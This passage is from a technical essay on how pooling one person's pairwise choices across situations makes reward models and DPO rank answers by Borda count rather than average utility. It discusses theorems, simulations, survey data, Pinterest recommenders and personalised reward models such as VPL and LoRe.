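|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Output a beats each of the others 60% of the time. Output b beats a 40% of the time and c 90% of the time, so its average win rate is 65%, and the pooled model ranks it first even though a has more than twice b's average utility. In all three pairs, most choices favour the output with the higher average utility, so majority preference doesn't cause the error. Raising the 10 in the table to 1,000 wouldn't change the log.

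Partly random choices carry some information about how strong a preference is, because under the Bradley–Terry model a larger utility gap makes the preferred answer win more often. But the win rate soon levels off, and widening the gap from three points to thirty raises it by less than five percentage points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem with artificial data. Outputs were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility equalled the number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average utility was still the number. The fitted scores followed Borda count rather than average utility. By the identity, output 1.0, which has the highest average utility, ranks level with output 0.45.

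They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the original data, the prompt often indicated which criterion applied, so they used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. The figure for the pooled model was 25.1%, a blend that matches neither criterion. The hidden variable in this experiment was the labelling criterion, not a person's situation.

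Weak sensitivity to preference strength is a fault in some cases but not others. Suppose someone often asks a coding assistant how to run the same database command. Nine times in ten they are working on a disposable copy, and a reminder to make a backup first lowers the answer's utility by 1. The tenth time the data are real, and the reminder raises it by 50. The reminder raises utility by 4.1 on average, but answers with the reminder win only 34% of comparisons, so a pooled reward model learns to score them lower than answers without it.

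Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that when preferences come from many people, catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. This is an argument for limiting the influence of strong preferences. It has less force within one person's life, because the person who loses the database also found the reminders annoying and can weigh one against the other. It keeps some force when the strong preference is a temptation, such as the listener's preference for a distracting song during work. But the fit compresses strong preferences in both temptations and emergencies because it has no way to distinguish them.

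### When pooling does no harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the pooled ranking agrees with average utility. In a given situation, an output's utility departs from its average by some amount. The rankings agree if these departures are independent and identically distributed across outputs, and the difference between two of them has a nonzero probability of falling close to zero on either side.

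Suppose output a has a higher average utility than output b. Output a then beats any third output at least as often as b does, because it has the same noise and a higher average. It also beats b more than half the time, because the noise favours neither. Adding up these comparisons gives output a the higher Borda count.

Slips and passing lapses of attention could plausibly meet the condition, but the effects of situations usually don't. On the commute, the short answer's utility is 1.5 points above its average and the long answer's is 1.5 below. At the desk, the signs reverse. These departures aren't independent, since one determines the other. They aren't identically distributed either, because the medium answer's utility never changes. Any situation that changes how much a person values a feature, such as length or formality, will shift the utilities of all outputs with that feature together.

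The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The commuter's log violates it and still produces the right order when the two situations supply equal shares. Pooling also orders a and b correctly if the person prefers a to b in every situation, because a then has a better chance than b of beating each rival in each situation, and therefore a higher Borda count.

That guarantee assumes that each output's score can be set independently. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which lets them score new outputs. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and co-authors about models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For some sets of outputs and raters, the best-fitting weights rank one output above another that every rater prefers. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may get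 a unanimous pair wrong. With situations in place of raters, a pooled model could rank an answer below one that the person likes less in every situation. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

### Why more comparisons do not recover the average

In some cases, no training method can recover average utilities from the same log, because different preferences produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two outputs and two equally common situations. Output a always has a utility of 0. In one version of the person, b has a utility of 3 in one situation and −1 in the other. In another version, b has utilities of 1 and −3. If the person always picks the better output, both versions choose b half of the time. But b is better than a on average in the first version (+1) and worse in the second (−1). Any method that uses only the comparisons must rank the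 outputs the same way for both versions, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

The difficulty remains when choices are random. The person who sometimes needs the backup reminder picks it 34% of the time, and so does someone who mildly dislikes it on every occasion, by 0.65 points. Their logs are indistinguishable, although the reminder is worth 4.1 points on average to the first person and −0.65 to the second.

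Shirali and colleagues prove the impossibility for any continuous model of choice. In one argument, they make the preferences rarer and stronger at the same rate. For example, someone might be indifferent on 999 occasions in a thousand and care a thousand times as much on the remaining one. The average utilities stay the same, but the person's log of choices approaches a series of coin tosses, with almost no trace of the one situation that matters.

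The source of the problem is the curve in the logistic function. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the chance of choosing an output rose in a straight line with the utility gap, averaging the chances would be the same as averaging the gaps. With a curve, it isn't. Shirali and colleagues give an approximation for the error. If Δ is the utility gap between two outputs in a given situation and Δ̄ is its average, then

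E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ),

where σ″ is the second derivative, which is negative when Δ̄ is positive. The more the gap varies between situations, the closer the pooled rate comes to 50%. The commuter's average gap between medium and short is 0.5, and a person with that gap on every occasion would choose the medium answer 62% of the time. The pooled log shows 57.5%. When situations shift utilities only slightly, the variance is small and the error is minor.

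Estimating the variance requires some information about which choices belong together. Shirali and colleagues, who study differences between people, show that pairs of choices by the same annotator are enough for this correction. For one person, the equivalent would be pairs of choices made in the same situation. A rater ID can't identify these pairs, because it groups the commuter's choices on the train with those at the desk.

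Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a system could lose in the worst case. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each gap by a constant k before applying the logistic function, so a larger k means less random choices. If each user supplies one comparison, the best achievable average utility can exceed what any given method achieves by a factor of at least

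(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

The commuter's utilities run from 0 to 3, which corresponds to k = 3 and a factor of 1.66, so even the best method would obtain at most about 60% of the achievable utility in the worst case. For large k, the lower bound on this factor is about twice as high for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues write about populations of users, but their argument also applies to one person if each comparison comes from a freshly drawn situation. The argument concerns only the worst case. With equal shares, the commuter's own log leads to the medium answer, which has the highest average utility.

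### The choice of outputs to compare

An output's Borda count depends on which other outputs it is compared with. The distribution D appears in the formula for B(a), so changing which outputs the developer samples can change the ranking even when the person's preferences stay the same. Shirali and colleagues show that a small change can be enough, using two equally common types of user. These types could also represent one person in two situations.

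| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Situation B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Outputs 1 and 2 appear equally often, and output 3 appears rarely. When output 3 makes up 2% of the sample, the fit ranks output 2 first. At 4%, it ranks output 1 first. Outputs 1 and 2 are nearly tied when compared directly, so a slightly better record against output 3 decides their order. More data would not correct this, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and gives every output some chance of appearing in both versions.

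To measure how common such reversals are with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each possible reply, then calculated Borda rankings under different sampling distributions. For 306 questions (20%), some change from uniform sampling altered the ranking, and for 136 it altered the top choice. In half of these cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. This shows that the sensitivity also occurs with values estimated from real survey data, but because the groups were made up of different people, the 20% doesn't estimate how often one person's pooled ranking would change.

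Sampling is likely to be uneven for chatbots because developers usually generate the outputs with a language model. Halpern and colleagues note that such a model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding one near-duplicate of this kind can substantially change the rewards learned by the standard fit with a penalty on large scores.

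The commuter's case shows how this happens. Suppose that 66% of the votes come from the commute and every answer appears equally often. With one short, one medium and one long answer, the short one has the highest Borda count, 58.4% against 57.5% for the medium one. Now suppose we add a paraphrase of the long answer that the person values exactly as much as the original. The medium answer does better against long answers than the short one does, and long answers are now two of the three rivals each of them faces. The medium answer moves into first place, with 60.8% against 60.4% for the short one, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

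Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases count about as much as one answer. The developer has to decide how to measure similarity. The remedy corrects for which outputs appear in the log but not for which situations appear.

### Direct preference optimisation has the same problem

The derivation applies almost unchanged to DPO, because DPO's implicit reward replaces r(a) in the same loss. Shirali and colleagues prove that with enough data this reward ranks outputs by Borda count under the sampling distribution. DPO therefore increases probability by the largest factor for the outputs with the highest pooled win rates. In Gölz and colleagues' set-up, DPO and ordinary RLHF are equivalent and lose the same amount of average utility.

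DPO's results can depend on how often each pair is sampled, even when the data don't mix situations. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with unlimited data from a single Bradley–Terry model and a language model that isn't flexible enough to represent the best solution. Depending on the pair frequencies, DPO moves the language model in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all. When it moves in the wrong direction, expected reward falls below its starting level, whereas fitting an accurate reward model first would have raised it. A change in a DPO-trained system when different pairs are chosen therefore doesn't by itself show that the data mix several situations.

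Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B language model on HH-RLHF prompts and replies, with labels from three simulated types of user who preferred different reply lengths. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the average of the three rewards on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO agreed on 67.4%. Training instead on labels that all three types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. This suggests that mixing lowered each method's agreement by about four points and that most of DPO's shortfall had other causes. But the experiment measured only agreement with the average reward. A model could do well on that measure and still predict each type's choices poorly, as the commuter's pooled model does.

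### Which situation gets the most weight

A situation's weight in the pooled ranking depends first on how many votes are cast in it, which may not match how often the person uses the assistant there. The same person may be more willing to read two answers and vote when sitting at a desk with a few spare minutes than when standing on a train.

Suppose the commuter who casts four votes at the desk for every one on the train reads 80% of their answers on the train. The long answer wins 69% of its comparisons on average, so the pooled model ranks it first. Weighted by actual use, always giving the long answer would provide an average utility of 0.6, compared with 2.4 for always giving the short one. The developer might reasonably read the votes as strong evidence that this user likes detail.

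How decisively the person chooses in a context also affects that context's weight. Suppose the numbers of votes are equal again, but the commuter taps more carelessly on the train, so each utility gap there has only half its usual effect on the choice. The long answer's average win rate rises to 53% and the short answer's falls to 40%, although neither answer's average utility has changed. Careless votes are closer to coin tosses, so they affect the ranking less. This may be welcome where the person had no real preference, but it isn't where they were distracted by the same circumstances that made them want a short answer.

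Neither factor measures how much a situation matters to the person. The database user's one dangerous command in ten counts for a tenth of the votes, and the size of the possible loss adds almost nothing to its weight. Collecting more feedback in the same way makes the estimates more precise but doesn't change these weights.

A developer who knew how often the person used the assistant in each situation could correct the first imbalance by giving more weight to comparisons from the underrepresented situation. But the developer would also need to know which comparisons came from which situation, and the pooled log doesn't record that.

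## When the best output on average suits no situation

The commuter wants a short answer on the train and a long one at the desk, but a pooled reward model ranks the medium answer first. The medium answer is the mean-best output, meaning it has the highest average utility across situations, so the ranking is correct by that standard. Whether the result is bad depends on what one thinks is wrong with the medium answer.

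### Three complaints about an averaged output

A person can prefer an alternative to a given output in every situation, though not always the same alternative. The output can also be unacceptable in every situation, meaning its utility is always below the minimum the person would accept. Or a single alternative can be better in every situation, in which case economists say that the alternative dominates the output.

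The medium answer isn't the best answer in either situation, and whether it is acceptable depends on the minimum utility a person needs. Its utility is 2 in both situations, which is enough for someone who needs at least 1 but not for someone who needs at least 2.5. Pairwise comparisons don't record this minimum, so both people could produce the same log. An output can therefore have the highest average utility and the highest Borda count and still be unacceptable in every situation.

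However, the output that ranks first by average utility or Borda count can't be dominated by any other output in the data. An output that is better than another in every situation has the higher average utility and, as explained earlier, the higher Borda count.

That condition matters in practice. Suppose the assistant could write a long answer that opens with a two-line summary. The person reads only the summary on the train and the whole answer at the desk. The answer is worth 2.5 in both places, so it dominates the medium answer. But if the assistant never wrote such an answer while the developer was collecting comparisons, the medium answer still ranks first among the logged answers.

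The guarantee can also fail for reward models that score an output by a weighted sum of fixed features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* with two groups of voters, but their counterexample works equally well with one person in two situations. Suppose the features are length and clarity, and the person values both equally at the desk but cares only about brevity on the train. The data contain a long clear answer, a medium-length clear answer and a short unclear one, and most comparisons come from the desk. The best-fitting weight is then positive for length and zero for clarity.

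Adding a near-copy of each answer barely changes the fit. If the copy of the short answer is slightly shorter than the original and gains twice as much in clarity as it loses in length, the person prefers it in both situations, for its clarity at the desk and its brevity on the train. The model, however, scores it lower than the original because it is shorter.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the failure can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Their "voters" are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the proofs don't require different people. They explain that disagreement penalizes large score differences, which limits how far apart the model can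 score outputs. Within that limit, fitting gives priority to comparisons that are common or that involve very different outputs, so a small improvement that every voter agrees on may get too little weight.

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under suitable assumptions, the guarantee holds for a weighted-sum model if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two outputs always differ by the same amount. Ordinary preference data are unlikely to meet these conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a different fitting method that produces fewer violations of the guarantee than the usual one. If a reward model prefers a dominated answer, the cause is the model's limits or the data's coverage, since averaging over situations can't produce that result by itself.

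### How the shape of utility decides the outcome

Suppose the person's ideal answer length is 50 words on the train and 650 at the desk, both situations are equally common, and the assistant can write an answer of any length. The best length on average depends on how an answer loses value as its length moves away from the ideal.

A common assumption is squared-distance loss. If m_s is the ideal in situation s, then u(a, s) = −(a − m_s)². Averaging over situations gives

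E_s[u(a, s)] = −(a − m̄)² − Var(m_s),

where m̄ is the average of the ideals. The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best output is m̄, or 350 words. This holds however far apart the ideals are. Being 600 words off costs four times as much as being 300 words off, so it is better to miss by 300 every time than by 600 half the time. If the loss were proportional to the distance itself, every length from 50 to 650 would be equally good on average, and any imbalance between the situations would move the best length all the way to the more common ideal.

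With a bell-shaped utility, the result can be the opposite:

u(a, s) = exp(−(a − m_s)² / (2w²)).

Here w is the width of the bell. An output close to the ideal is worth almost 1, and an output several widths away is worth almost nothing, so moving it further away makes little difference. For two equally common situations, the midpoint between the two ideals is the best output on average only if the ideals are at most 2w apart.

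The reason is the bell's curvature. Moving from the midpoint towards one ideal brings a gain in one situation and a loss in the other. The loss is larger than the gain within a distance w of the peak, where the bell curves downwards, and smaller beyond w, where it curves upwards. The midpoint is half the gap from each ideal, so the switch comes when the ideals are 2w apart. The best output then moves away from the midpoint quickly as the gap widens. With ideals 2.2w apart, it is already two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to one of them.

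In the example, the ideals are 600 words apart. The table compares a tolerant person with a fussy one.

| Width of the bell | Value of 350 words in either situation | Best length on average | Its value in the two situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 0.75 | 350 words | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| 100 words | 0.01 | About 50 or 650 words | About 1 and 0 |

Under squared-distance loss, the mean-best output can be far from what the person wants in both situations. Under the bell shape with two equally common situations, a midpoint that wins is worth at least 0.61 in each, so it is still useful in both. Once the ideals are far enough apart, the mean-best output under the bell shape suits one situation and works poorly in the other. If one situation is more common, the output suits that one.

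The realistic shape depends on the feature. An answer of intermediate length is usually still readable, but someone who writes to clients in German and to family in French has no use for a letter that is half in each language.

With the commuter's original utilities (3 for the favourite, 2 for the medium answer and 0 for the other extreme), the medium answer has the highest average utility because the first step away from the favourite loses 1 point and the second loses 2. If the medium answer had a utility of 1 instead of 2, its average would be 1, against 1.5 for the others, and it would win only 42.5% of its comparisons. The pooled model would then rank it last, so Borda count has no built-in preference for the middle.

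It may be impossible to infer the shape of the utility curve from the log. Someone who always picks the answer closer to their ideal makes the same choices under squared-distance loss and under either bell curve, although the best answer is 350 words under two of these and about 50 or 650 under the third. Choices with some randomness provide more information about the shape, but the pooled ranking can still place a compromise above answers with higher average utility. This happens in an invented case where the person has strong preferences and the log includes a clumsily worded version of the medium answer.

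| | Short | Medium | Clumsy medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Desk | 0 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Average utility | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Average win rate | 52% | 62% | 33% | 52% |

The medium answer has the highest Borda count because it usually beats the clumsy version in both situations, while the short and long answers each lose to the clumsy version in one. If anything below 5 is useless to this person, the pooled model ranks the medium answer first even though it is useless in both situations and two other answers have more than twice its average utility. Without the clumsy version, the medium answer would come last by just over one percentage point.

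### The medium-length summary

Under the heading "mediocrity promotion", Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary ranks last by average utility but first by Borda count. Against the short summary, it wins 73% of the time with type A or type C and 5% of the time with type B. Its average win rate is 50.3%, and by symmetry it has the same average against the long summary.

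The example is less clear-cut than its heading suggests. The medium summary leads the short one by only 0.3 percentage points, so a developer would need about 95,000 comparisons of the two for an even chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With fewer, chance could easily decide the order. The heading also isn't strictly true, because the medium summary is type C's favourite. Without type C, it would win only 39% of its comparisons and come last. The example does show that a few mild preferences can outweigh a strong one.

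The arithmetic is the same if A, B and C are one person in different situations. Type A could be a researcher reading closely, type B the same researcher sorting through a pile of papers, and type C the same researcher reading out of curiosity. But the judgement about which summary is better may change. The medium summary gives every reader something, whereas the short one is worth 4 to type B and nothing to the others. If A, B and C are different people, a developer might choose the medium summary for fairness. If they are one person, the same reader who finds the short summary useless on some occasions finds it very useful on others. That strengthens the case for maximising the average, which here counts against the medium summary.

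### The electric-vehicle survey

Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in real answers to a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the respondents into those who leaned Republican (45%), those who leaned Democratic (48%) and the rest (7%). They treated each possible reply as an output and estimated its utility for each group from the share of the group that chose it.

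"Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third most popular reply in each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. It was the most popular reply among Republicans and the second most popular in the smallest group. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between replies changed which reply had the highest Borda count.

In this real-data example, the Borda winner is best for no group, though it may still be acceptable to all of them. The utilities are hard to interpret because they measure how common a reply was, not how strongly anyone felt about it. Survey respondents also weren't choosing a reply for other people to receive. Shirali and colleagues picked this question as an illustration, and in most of the survey questions they examined, Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking, possibly because the groups answered alike.

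For one person, the survey shows only that pooling could put a reply first that the person never ranked first, if their preferences differed between three situations as much as these groups' answers did. Political leanings last for years, unlike situations, and their shares of the population are known, while a developer usually has to guess how often a user is in each situation.

### Averaging one person's interests

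The clearest example involving a single person comes from Pinterest, where users save images called pins. Pinterest represents each pin as a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and similar pins have similar embeddings. A simple recommender averages the embeddings of the pins a user has saved and looks for other pins near that average. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes a user interested in painting, shoes and science fiction. The average of the embeddings of one pin from each interest falls in a region best described as "energy boosting breakfast".

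The geometry is the same as for squared-distance loss, because the average of several points minimizes the total squared distance to them. Suppose the three interests are unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0 between any two (1 means the same direction). The breakfast pin, which points in the direction of their average, then has a similarity of 0.58 to each interest, while a pin that matches shoes exactly averages only 0.33 across the three. If a recommendation's value were its similarity to the user's interests, the breakfast pin would be best on average. But Pal and colleagues count a recommendation as relevant only if its similarity to a pin the user goes on to save or click is at least 0.8. By that standard, the shoe pin matches one interest and the breakfast pin matches none.

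The PinnerSage researchers call the breakfast case a toy example, and their larger tests don't show that it is typical. Their system groups each user's pins into clusters and represents each cluster by one of its own pins, so a representation can't be far from everything the user has pinned. The tests measured how many of the pins that users later acted on were close to a recommendation. The improvements below are relative to a system that used only the user's latest pin.

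| How the system represents the user | Improvement in relevance |
|---|---|
| One average that favours recent pins | 28% |
| One pin from one cluster | 33% |
| Pins from up to three clusters | 110% |

Replacing the average with one real pin added only five percentage points, which suggests that averages did not often land among irrelevant items. Most of the gain came from covering several interests at once. In live experiments with equal numbers of recommendations, PinnerSage got 4% more saves and clicks than the averaging system on the home page and 20% more in shopping.

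A later Pinterest system failed in the other way. Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* that when a neural network learned a single embedding for each user, the user's main interests tended to dominate the rest. One user had saved pins about food and education, but the top recommendations included neither. This resembles the bell-shaped case with distant ideals, where the best single output serves one situation and neglects the other.

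Fan and colleagues gave each user several embeddings, some from clusters of past activity and some from topics the user had chosen to follow. Saves on the home page rose by 1.09%. In a separate comparison, seven clusters raised saves by 0.86%, but two lowered them by 0.53%, perhaps because two clusters missed some major interests.

These results are more relevant than the survey because they concern one user at a time. But they involve interests rather than situations, and a user may have several interests on the same visit. A page of recommendations can also cover shoes, painting and science fiction together, while a chatbot normally gives one answer. Neither system learned from pairwise comparisons.

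Direct evidence from language models is very thin. In a small simulation, Shirali and colleagues placed 40 possible responses on a circle and defined three types of user, whose ideal responses were at −10, 0 and 10 relative to the prompt. Average utility was highest near −10 and 10, but a system trained with DPO favoured responses near 0. When they corrected the training using pairs of choices by the same user, the system's responses shifted towards −10 and 10. The simulation shows that training can produce the middle output the theory predicts, but 0 was again one type's ideal, and the system was not a language model. Their Llama-3-8B experiment, described earlier, used a language model but didn't test whether the trained model's answers suited any of the simulated users.

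No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on one real person's choices, pooled across situations, and then has that person judge the model's answers in each situation. The claim that pooling produces answers that suit none of a person's situations therefore rests on theory, simulations and an analogy with recommender systems.

### When a compromise is a good answer

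Some experiments have found that people like compromises, but all of them involve disagreement between people. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements from the opinions, and a reward model picked the one with the highest predicted average agreement. On questions that had divided the group, everyone agreed with at least one of the system's statements 40.8% of the time. In 65% of cases, participants also preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion from another member.

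That second comparison leaves out each participant's own opinion. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. The study showed 50 raters pairs of views about how to make a public place safer or more welcoming, and told each rater to adopt one side. Raters then scored the other side's proposal and four compromises written by a language model, but their own side's proposal wasn't an option. Two of the compromises came from a method that revised each draft until it was about equally close to both views. Together, these two were the first choice 77% of the time, and the other side's proposal never was. For the commuter, this is like comparing the medium answer with the long one on the train, where the medium answer wins 88% of the time. It shows that the compromise is better than the wrong extreme, but the compromise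 could still be best in no situation.

Both systems also had an advantage over a pooled reward model because they received the separate views as input. When Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out of the input without telling the group, those members' agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. Finding a good compromise therefore depends partly on knowing the separate views. A pooled log doesn't record that the short and long answers each suit a different situation.

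A stronger defence of averaged outputs is that people often find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses to prompts on contested local topics as acceptable or not, rather than choose a winner. There were 107 prompts with three responses each. Three participants judged each prompt, and they accepted more than one response in 70% of the 321 judgements. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more participants.

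If prompts typically have more than one acceptable response, being best in no situation is often a minor fault. Chua and colleagues point out that the usual comparison format hides this, because it produces a winner even when both answers would do. However, a compromise has to be acceptable in every situation, and majority acceptance doesn't establish that. When Chua and colleagues counted only responses that all three participants accepted, the share of prompts with more than one acceptable response fell from 79% to 21.5%. The study is also small, and it measured acceptance across people and prompts. Nineteen of the 20 participants accepted different combinations of responses on different prompts, but because the prompts differed, this doesn't show that anyone's standards changed with their situation.

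Averaging is also easier to defend for one person than for a group. When a developer gives a group the output with the highest average utility, some people may lose every time so that others can gain. The same commuter puts up with a medium answer on the train and at the desk, and might reasonably agree to that if the assistant can't tell where they are. This argument is weaker when the loss in one situation is severe or irreversible, as it is for the person who runs a database command on real data without a backup. It also doesn't support choosing a Borda winner with a low average utility, such as the medium answer in the example with the clumsy version, because the person would lose overall by agreeing to it.

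Even a compromise that the person would accept is worth less to them than what an assistant that knew the situation would provide. For the commuter, that assistant would provide an average utility of 3 instead of 2. For the tolerant reader with ideals of 50 and 650 words, it would provide 1 instead of 0.75, and for the fussy reader, 1 instead of about 0.5. The fussy reader loses more than the tolerant one, but their pooled output would be a short answer or a long one that was right about half the time, so a developer looking for suspiciously average answers would not notice anything wrong.

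## Why a separate reward model for each user can leave the mixing in place

If one reward model can't suit everyone, a developer can fit a separate one for each person. Many methods now do this, and they directly address disagreement between people. But a model whose only inputs are the prompt and the person still averages over that person's situations. The commuter's log contains only one person and one prompt, so even a perfect per-user model would be the same as the pooled model.

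Barreto and colleagues argue for personalisation with a game in which a player picks one of two answers and a randomly drawn user then judges it. Telling the player beforehand who the user is can only help, because the player can follow that user's usual choice instead of the crowd's. But when the user is the commuter and the options are a short and a long answer, a player who knows only who the user is wins half the time, while one who also knows whether the commuter is on the train wins 95% of the time.

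### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduced VPL, which infers a user vector z from a few of the user's past choices. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding. For each past choice, a small network combines the embeddings of the two responses into a summary. An attention layer then merges the summaries into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over z, written q(z | past choices). To score a new answer, the model draws a z from this distribution, attaches it to the answer's embedding and feeds both to another network, which outputs the reward r(x, a, z).

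Training adjusts the encoder and the reward network together. For a new choice of a over b by the same user, it maximises

E_{z∼q}[log σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z))] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective with the user vector as an extra input. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from a fixed prior p(z), so the vector should carry information about the user only where it improves predictions. In training, each choice appears with several different samples of the user's other choices.

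Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, each of whom always preferred the response rated higher on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed the response pairs that all users agreed on. With two users and a reward model built on GPT-2, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

These gains have not always carried over to other set-ups. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran VPL with two other small language models on data built the same way, and VPL scored about 50% with two users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* attributes such failures to sparse feedback, which can cause the encoder to produce nearly the same vector for every user.

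Poddar and colleagues explicitly assume that past choices accurately represent the user, which is the more basic problem when a person has several situations. They tested this assumption by reversing some of the past choices at random. VPL still beat the ordinary model when a quarter were reversed, but it did no better when half were reversed, because the history then contained no information about the user. The commuter's choices between short and long answers also split evenly, although each choice is nearly certain once the situation is known.

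A small sample from such a history can also mislead. If the encoder reads four randomly drawn short-or-long choices by the commuter, all four will favor the same length about one time in eight. A model trained on people with steady tastes would treat this as strong evidence that the commuter prefers that length.

A flexible encoder might learn to distinguish a divided history from an indifferent one, but this wouldn't solve the problem, because the model still has only one score per answer for any given z. In their robot-control experiments, Poddar and colleagues put different users' scores on the same scale by replacing each output's raw score with its average predicted chance of beating other outputs, which is the user's own Borda count.

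### User vectors over shared features

A simpler design makes the score a weighted sum of K features that all users share:

r_h(x, a) = w_h1 φ_1(x, a) + … + w_hK φ_K(x, a).

The features φ come from a neural network, and the user vector w_h contains person h's weights. The developer fits the features and the vectors together during training. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which requires far less data. Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

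In Barreto and colleagues' main experiments, simulated raters liked or disliked each of 13 text properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for new users on the PRISM ratings of chatbot replies, against 61% for a model without personalisation. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released LoRe code formatted chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy in their replication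 fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. They say the bug also affected the published figures, citing private correspondence with the LoRe researchers.

The theory behind these methods can also lead developers to collect data that hide how a person's choices depend on the situation. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. Collecting more choices per rater reduces the part of the bound due to variation within each rater, but only adding raters reduces the part due to variation between them. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is tightest with one comparison from each of many raters. This design is sensible if people have fixed tastes, but one choice per person can't show how anyone's choices vary. Even unlimited choices from each rater would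 only make the estimated loss more precise, without improving the best possible predictions of a model that isn't given the situation.

### The commuter's user vector

Suppose there are two shared features. The first is length, coded −1 for the short answer, 0 for the medium one and 1 for the long one. The second is 1 for the medium answer and 0 for the others. Together, these features can reproduce the commuter's utilities exactly in either situation, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices.

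| Choices used to fit the vector | Weight on length | Weight on medium |
|---|---|---|
| Commute only | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Desk only | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0.30 |
| Four desk votes for every commute vote | 0.68 | 0.34 |

In each situation, length has three times the weight of the medium feature. When the situations have equal shares, the fitted vector has zero weight on length and a small positive weight on medium answers. Barreto and colleagues interpret each weight as how much the rater values that feature, but here the weight on length is zero because two strong, opposite preferences cancel out.

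LoRe's non-negative weights don't prevent this. If one shared feature favours short answers and another favours long ones, the commuter can have equal weight on both. The commuter's weight vector then looks different from an indifferent person's, but the two features still cancel in the score.

Suppose two people have exactly the commuter's preferences, but one casts 80% of their votes at the desk and the other casts 80% on the train. Their fitted weights on length are 0.68 and −0.68. Separate vectors predict 71% of their choices, while one shared vector predicts 55%. The vectors differ only because the two people vote in different places, but the gain in accuracy makes it look as if they have opposite tastes. When the person who mostly votes at the desk takes the train, the personalised model gives the highest score to the long answer, which has a utility of 0 there.

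### When personalisation appears to add nothing

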